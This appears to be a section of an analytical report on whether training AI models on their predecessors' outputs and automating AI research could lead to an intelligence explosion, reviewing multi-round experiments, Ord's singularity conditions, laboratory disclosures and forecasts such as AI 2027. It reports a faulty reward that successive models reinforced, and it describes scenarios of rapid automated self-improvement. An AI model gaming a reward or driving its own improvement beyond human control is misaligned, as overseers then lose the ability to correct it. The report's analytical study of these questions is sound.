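The longest of the recent or detailed series comes from *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, which used a 774-million-parameter model and about 25,000 statements from the library of the proof language Lean. In each round, the model searched once for a proof of each statement. The researchers then fine-tuned the same starting model on the library's proofs and all the proofs found so far. The problems, the amount of search and the starting model stayed the same, so the series isolates the effect of repetition unusually well.

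Over eight rounds, the share of held-out statements that the model proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The share rose linearly with the logarithm of the round number. On this trend, the first round adds about 2.0 points and the eighth about 0.3, with the gain from round k shrinking roughly as 1/k. Another two points would take nine more rounds, and the next two points 18 more.

The starting model proved 66.3% of the same statements when it had eight searches for each. Based on interpolation between one and eight searches, all eight rounds of training raised the proof rate about as much as giving the starting model four searches per statement instead of one. That is equivalent to 0.6 orders of magnitude of test-time compute, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude of training compute if the 0.7 rule holds for formal proofs. Eight constant rounds in the illustrative model would have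 added 5.6 orders of magnitude.

Amplification still worked for the last model, even though the gains from further rounds were small. With 64 searches per statement instead of one, the first model gained 15.7 points and the last gained 13.2. But the loop used only one search per statement in each round, and the number of training statements with a proof rose from 17,390 to 19,476. That is about 260 new statements per round on average, so each new training set was nearly the same as the last.

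Even so, repeated training was a better use of compute than more search. The loop with retraining improved faster than one that only repeated the search, both before and after the researchers adjusted for the extra compute that training used.

The difference was clearest on 5,600 artificial inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The loop eventually proved six at the highest level without being given an example at that level, while repeated search without training proved none there. The model evidently used the easier problems as steps towards harder ones, as in STaR's experiments on addition.

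The researchers also added these inequalities and 327 textbook and competition problems that they had formalised by hand, which raised the gain on a separate set of competition problems from 2.8 points to 5.1. The model solved only 100 of the 327, which suggests that there were too few problems of intermediate difficulty. A full run used about 2,000 chip-days. At the researchers' figure of 0.1 chip-hours per search, searches on the training problems account for about 1,100 of those, or more than half.

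Other multi-round experiments are shorter or less controlled. *OptProver* (2026) applied expert iteration to formal proofs, including proofs about optimisation. The first round brought by far the largest gain, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 32. The gain with 32 attempts suggests that the model solved additional problems, rather than only solving the same ones more reliably. Each later round added less than the one before, because the remaining problems needed long proofs in which a single error invalidates the whole proof.

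*Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions. With STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy first rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy questions. With HSIR, a new method that collected more of the difficult examples, accuracy rose in every round, but by less each time. The researchers take this as a sign of an upper limit, although gains that shrink as 1/k, where k is the round number, would look much the same over five rounds and have no such limit.

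The image judges gained 10% in the first round and an average of 3% in each later one. Assuming three later rounds, that average would be 2.9% if the gain halved each round and 3.6% if it fell as 1/k, where k is the round number. Scores fluctuated on some tests, so this difference is too small to show which pattern the gains followed.

| Experiment | Rounds | Gain per round | What stayed fixed | At the end |
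|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* | 8 | about 2.0 points, falling to 0.3 | problems, search per round, starting model | still rising slowly |
| *OptProver* | several | largest in the first, then smaller | exact proof checking | still rising slowly |
| *Better, Faster*, STaR and ReST-EM | 5 | positive, then negative | model size, medical test | below the peak |
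| *Better, Faster*, HSIR | 5 | positive but shrinking | model size, medical test | still rising slowly |
| *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* | 4 | 10%, then 3% on average | no human labels | still rising on average |
| Song and colleagues, models judging themselves | 2 to 3 | gain from selection fell to almost zero | model size, grade-school mathematics | little left to select |

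Song and colleagues also tried asking for verdicts with multiple-choice questions, a cruder method, and the gain from selection, G_k, disappeared after a single round. In the formal-proof experiment, G_k remained large, but too little of it reached the student. The first failure calls for a better verifier, and the second calls for more varied problems.

None of these series shows constant or growing gains. They all used small or older models, and most reused the same problems in every round, which makes shrinking gains likely from the start. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for far longer, but each game had an exact result and its opponent improved along with it. A fair test of the optimistic case would need language tasks that meet both conditions, and enough rounds to tell slow growth from no growth.

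### What explosive growth would require

Shrinking gains don't by themselves rule out explosive growth. The mathematics depends more on how long each round takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied feedback loops in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Many earlier models treat such a loop as a continuous process in which capability A grows at the rate

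dA/dt = k·A^r

where k and r are constants. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects infinite capability, but such a curve might describe part of a real process.

Ord replaced the continuous process with separate rounds. A_n is the capability after n rounds, f(A_n) is what the next round adds, and T_n is the generation time, or how long round n takes:

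A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

time after n rounds = T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n

If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, a singularity is impossible however fast f grows, because only finitely many rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. For example, if each round adds the square of the current capability, growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at any given time.

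Ord proves that a singularity requires the gains to add up to infinity and the generation times to add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because infinitely many rounds fit into one unit of time, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on don't because their sum grows without limit.

A singularity requires both conditions, however easily one of them is met. Even multiplying A by 2^A in every round doesn't produce one if generation times shrink as 1/n, but adding 1/n to A in each round is enough if they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Gains like those in the formal-proof series would therefore satisfy the condition on gains if they continued forever. They can't continue forever in percentage points, since accuracy stops at 100%, but they might on a scale without an upper limit, such as effective training compute. Gains that halve each round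 fail the condition on any scale where their total is finite.

For the data loop, the condition on generation times is the harder one to meet. A singularity would require search, training and checking to keep getting faster, with no lower limit on the time they take. At the speed of Olmo 3's 56-day training run, a loop that repeats everything could complete about six rounds in a year, excluding the time to generate the data. A loop that repeats only the nine days of post-training could complete about 40. More chips would shorten these times, but a model still has to generate each trace one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a 100,000-token trace takes 17 minutes, and harder problems tend to need longer traces.

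Some feedback loops shorten their own rounds. Ord describes an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs doing research double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and all the doublings together take four years. Training on solved problems doesn't have this effect by itself, because a model that gets better at mathematics doesn't speed up its next training run unless someone also uses it to improve the chips, the software or the training method. Explosive growth would therefore need the data loop to be part of a larger loop of automated research.

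Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity. In the simple model of rounds, effective compute grows exponentially if every round adds the same number of orders of magnitude and takes the same time. It grows faster than that only if the gains increase or the rounds get shorter. Ord considers it plausible that automation would first shorten the rounds, making growth faster than exponential for a time. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would continue at a fast exponential rate and finally level off.

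The ceiling could be well below any general limit of intelligence. One cause Ord lists is that training data may lack information about many fields, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words. He also notes that even unlimited effective compute might not produce general ability, because current methods may make little progress where there is no clear way to grade an answer. In July 2026, he told Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

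A few good or bad rounds could not settle whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on the whole future course of the gains and generation times. Faster growth later can make up for a slow period. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

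## What laboratories report and what forecasters infer

The experiments that ran for several rounds all used small or older models. Leading laboratories have enough chips to run a data loop on current models, but they publish little about their training data. Outsiders therefore rely on occasional remarks by staff and inferences from the pace of progress.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5

At the livestreamed launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had used its earlier reasoning model o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics in a way the raw web could not (transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*). He said the breakthrough was to create data designed for teaching, rather than simply more data. He added that this interaction between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in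 which each model does more to produce the next one's training data.

This is a direct statement that a leading model was trained on its predecessor's output, but it leaves out most of the information needed to judge the effect. Bubeck didn't say which stage of training used the material. His comparison with the web suggests pre-training or mid-training, which use web text, though a curriculum could also consist of fine-tuning examples or problems for reinforcement learning. He also didn't say how much o3 wrote, whether it had extra test-time compute, what checked its output, or how GPT-5 would have performed without that material. Lessons on complex topics may also be closer to synthetic textbook chapters than to the edited searches that Branwen had in mind.

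Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Forward Future that the company had seen enough promise in synthetic data to use it for GPT-5, especially in programming. He didn't say which model generated the data or at which stage of training OpenAI used it. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), doesn't mention data from o3.

Another OpenAI employee called GPT-5 proof that synthetic data keeps working. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected such reactions in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought the model's lower rate of invented facts showed that synthetic data can help in some ways. But he thought the model as a whole showed that synthetic data falls short on general intelligence. Neither view isolates the effect of the data, because too much else changed between o3 and GPT-5.

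Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was surprised that the company had approved the phrase about self-improvement. OpenAI's safety framework treats recursive self-improvement above a certain speed as a critical risk that calls for halting development. Adler also noted that Bubeck didn't seem to be describing an especially fast loop, and spoke only of foreshadowing one.

### Later disclosures

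Public documents on later models add little. OpenAI's August 2026 safety document for GPT-5.6 uses the company's standard wording about "diverse datasets", which include public internet text. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. These descriptions are consistent with a corpus that contains many solutions from earlier models or none.

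OpenAI reported that training had given too much reward to mentions of goblins and other magical creatures, and that successive models had reinforced the habit. It removed the reward and filtered out training data in which creatures appeared for no good reason. The filtering suggests that some of the affected text came from earlier models, in which case the habit was passing from one generation to the next through data. But each model may also have learned it from the same faulty reward, and OpenAI's short statement doesn't distinguish between the two routes.

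One smaller developer claims to use the repeated method. *OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 has arrived* (2025) describes Cogito v2, a family of open models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", the procedure in Ord's second version. The largest matched or exceeded DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning traces 60% shorter, and all four together cost less than $3.5 million to train. Distillation should produce shorter traces at equal accuracy, but a comparison with R1 doesn't show how much each round added or whether the last one still helped.

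### AI systems that do AI research

Laboratories say much more about a different kind of feedback, in which AI systems write code, run experiments and repair training runs. This can speed up work even at a laboratory that trains only on human text, and a laboratory can run a data loop even if its staff write all their own code.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, had post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna after a short prompt from a researcher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an employee later said that most of the set-up already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it to the smaller model and started the run, which he said would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. In this account, Sol did engineering work, and nothing implies that Luna trained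 on Sol's answers. OpenAI had earlier described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", but Landymore notes in *Creation Myth* that the work consisted of less sensational tasks such as debugging and deployment.

The usual statistics also concern this second kind of feedback. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day in late August. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on an internal OpenAI index of AI research tasks. None of these figures measures training data. OpenAI concedes that its usage figures don't directly measure research progress either, since an agent can write a lot of useless code.

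The two kinds of feedback can affect each other. A coding agent can build practice environments or write the tests that check a model's solutions, and a model that learned from its predecessor's solutions may be a better coding agent. Still, the share of code a model writes doesn't measure how much its successor learns from its output.

Inconsistent use of the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. METR's (2026) note on definitions points out that some writers use it for any feedback from a model to its successors, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for improvement without human help. Bubeck's curriculum fits the first meaning but is not evidence of the other two.

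### The fast scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional AI company whose methods include repeated amplification and distillation. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises the wider path, in which AI first automates its own research, then within months generates data and practice environments for its successors and develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. It then needs only a little human data to enter a new field. It becomes able to transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement.

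In this scenario, automated researchers also remove whatever makes the data loop's gains shrink, for example by finding better verifiers or a way to learn more from each solution. Experiments in which a fixed method yields less every round therefore show how much the researchers would have to fix, and how often, but they don't refute the scenario.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects the step to efficient learning to come quickly. He argues that people prove it is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. The teenager, though, already has about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. The example also shows only that efficient learning is possible, not how long it would take to find an algorithm for it. Davidson also thinks that an AI that quickly learns law, computer games and drug discovery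 has probably mastered a general way of learning.

### Losses at each step

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that for improvement to run away, models must be able to keep improving themselves, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break all three conditions, and progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

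His main example is that automated research works best on a single measure, such as prediction loss on a test set. A more accurate model is not always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks.

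Lambert is writing mostly about AI doing research, but the objection also applies to the data loop. A filter that accepts correct answers is also a single measure, and repeated selection can strengthen a shortcut that works only on the training problems. The prediction of a linear trend is the weak point because whether a trend looks linear depends on the scale. The same growth in training compute is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an exponential curve on a linear one. Lambert identifies where gains get lost more convincingly than he predicts the curve's shape.

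### Data outside checkable domains

The sceptics whom Transformer interviewed say the obstacle is the data itself. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that even AI research requires skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing experiments or running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

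Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI laboratories, reports a similar shortage today. His company needs experts in hidden malicious instructions to build tasks that train a model to resist them, but there are few to hire. He benefits commercially from the view that such environments are hard to make, but he also knows how they are made. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, also named data and compute as bottlenecks, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026).

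On this view, synthetic data can't easily fill the gap, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real situation can't write realistic examples of it. SPICE partly gets around this by drawing its questions from documents, which helps with written knowledge but not with the unwritten knowledge that Reed is worried about.

Davidson replies that companies will pay for whatever data they need. Transformer reports that laboratories already spend billions of dollars a year on external data. Companies can hire experts and pay for recordings, but they can't make a two-year clinical trial finish in a month by spending more. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much new experience a capable learner needs. If Davidson is right, a small sample in each field would be enough, whereas the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert examples for every skill.

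### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplified calculation, it requires

r · s · c > 1

The first term, r, is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when reaching a given level of ability takes less training compute. The second, s, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, c, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

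They take both growth rates in r to be a tripling each year, so r = 1, and earlier work by Epoch AI gives c ≈ 6.5. The threshold is then s = 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per index point. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that s has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That would put the loop at about 60% of the threshold, though they think it is getting stronger.

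The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the published estimates they list for that rate differ widely. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for several of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
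| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the current s of 9% would already be enough, but the 9% is uncertain too. If the index rises by 15 points a year, an s of 9% implies that research productivity nearly quadruples every year. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If a twofold gain had built up over one year, s would be under 5%.

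Cunningham and colleagues also estimate s from spending, by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a coefficient of 0.15 to 0.3. They derive the coefficient from Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates between training and test-time compute. For s to be 9%, the budget share would have to be between 30% and 60%. They have no data on the share but think it is probably still low. If so, either the productivity reports are overstated or the exchange rates, which date from 2023, no longer apply.

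None of this measures the data loop separately. If GPT-5 learned more per token because of o3's curriculum, the gain would appear as higher algorithmic efficiency, mixed in with every other improvement in training. The fuller models also treat data as a separate input, which grows because better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more data. An AI that writes its successor's training data would link AI progress to data more directly. The 9% is based on engineers' productivity, which is little evidence of how strong that link is.

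Cunningham and colleagues allow for the problem of transfer by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate alone if successive efficiency gains improved the broad ones less and less, for instance because data on the broad abilities was scarce. In METR's note, two of the authors say that the evidence for this and other bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

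### What the capability index can show

Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Later data show roughly the same faster pace, with 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026 and a rate of about 16 for the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

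Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Given the value of c, multiplying effective compute by e adds 6.5 points to the index, so multiplying it by ten adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15. The index has therefore risen as if effective compute had grown tenfold each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of three. Together, these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch AI observed, so a data loop is not needed to explain the rise.

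A working loop with rising costs could produce the same line. Two laboratories could both use four times as much training compute each year. One makes its algorithms 2.5 times as efficient without using any model output. The other gets a factor of 1.6 from ordinary research and another 1.6 from training on its previous model's solutions. Each ends up with about ten times as much effective compute and gains about 15 points. But the second may have to double its spending on search every year to keep getting the 1.6 from model solutions, because harder problems lower its yield. The index records only scores, so this extra spending would not appear in it.

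The change in 2024 doesn't settle the matter either. If the same growth rates held before April 2024, the formula would have predicted gains of 16 to 18 points a year then too, about twice the actual pace. So unless the formula is a poor guide, something changed, and the rise of reasoning models is an obvious candidate. But reinforcement learning and longer answers could have raised scores without any model being trained on an earlier model's traces.

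A loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner should make the index rise faster over time. If the yearly gain had started at 15 points and grown by half each year, it would have passed 22 points in the second year, well outside the observed range. The index up to September 2026 is therefore hard to reconcile with a strongly accelerating loop, but it is compatible with a loop that contributes a constant amount. The steady pace also does not show that progress would continue without new resources, because laboratories were rapidly adding chips and staff throughout.

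### Predictions that separate the positions

The forecasters' arguments imply different results on three measures that are more informative than the index, though the forecasters don't present their views as tests of the data loop.

| Position | Accuracy with short answers | Tasks without reliable checks | Time between generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | large gains in every generation | catch up within months of automated research | shrinks quickly |
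| Lambert | gains continue, but much of each search is lost | limited by taste and conflicting goals | no sustained shortening |
| Reed and other data sceptics | large gains mainly in mathematics and code | improve as fast as people can supply data | long when new kinds of data are needed |
| Cunningham and colleagues | follows algorithmic efficiency | may lag behind research ability | shrinks without extra inputs only above the threshold |
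| No data loop | follows model size and ordinary training | follows ordinary training and human data | depends on chips, staff and research |

The right test of short answers is to give successive models the same small token limit on hard problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking beat o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. Either learning from o3's searches or training that penalises long answers could explain this. GPT-5 without thinking is a better test, because it has to rely on what is already in its parameters. Mowshowitz judged it not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. That is one user's impression, but users should have noticed an improvement in this mode if o3's curriculum had taught GPT-5 to solve many problems without long searches.

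Transfer is harder to test, because an automatic benchmark needs answers that a program or another model can mark. The steady rise of an index built from such benchmarks could hide slow progress on other tasks. GPT-5 improved outside mathematics and code. OpenAI reported that it gave about 80% fewer responses with factual errors than o3 when both models reasoned before answering, and an employee credited its better writing to new methods that he didn't describe. Neither result has been linked to o3's data. A better test would have experts compare successive models blind, on tasks the developers hadn't trained them for.

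Release dates are a poor guide to the time between model generations. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven months, but outsiders can't tell which versions in between had a new pre-training run. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government, so a public release can come well after training has ended.

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Two further figures would be more useful for understanding the data loop: the share of a model's training tokens that earlier models wrote, and the scores of a smaller model trained with and without those tokens.
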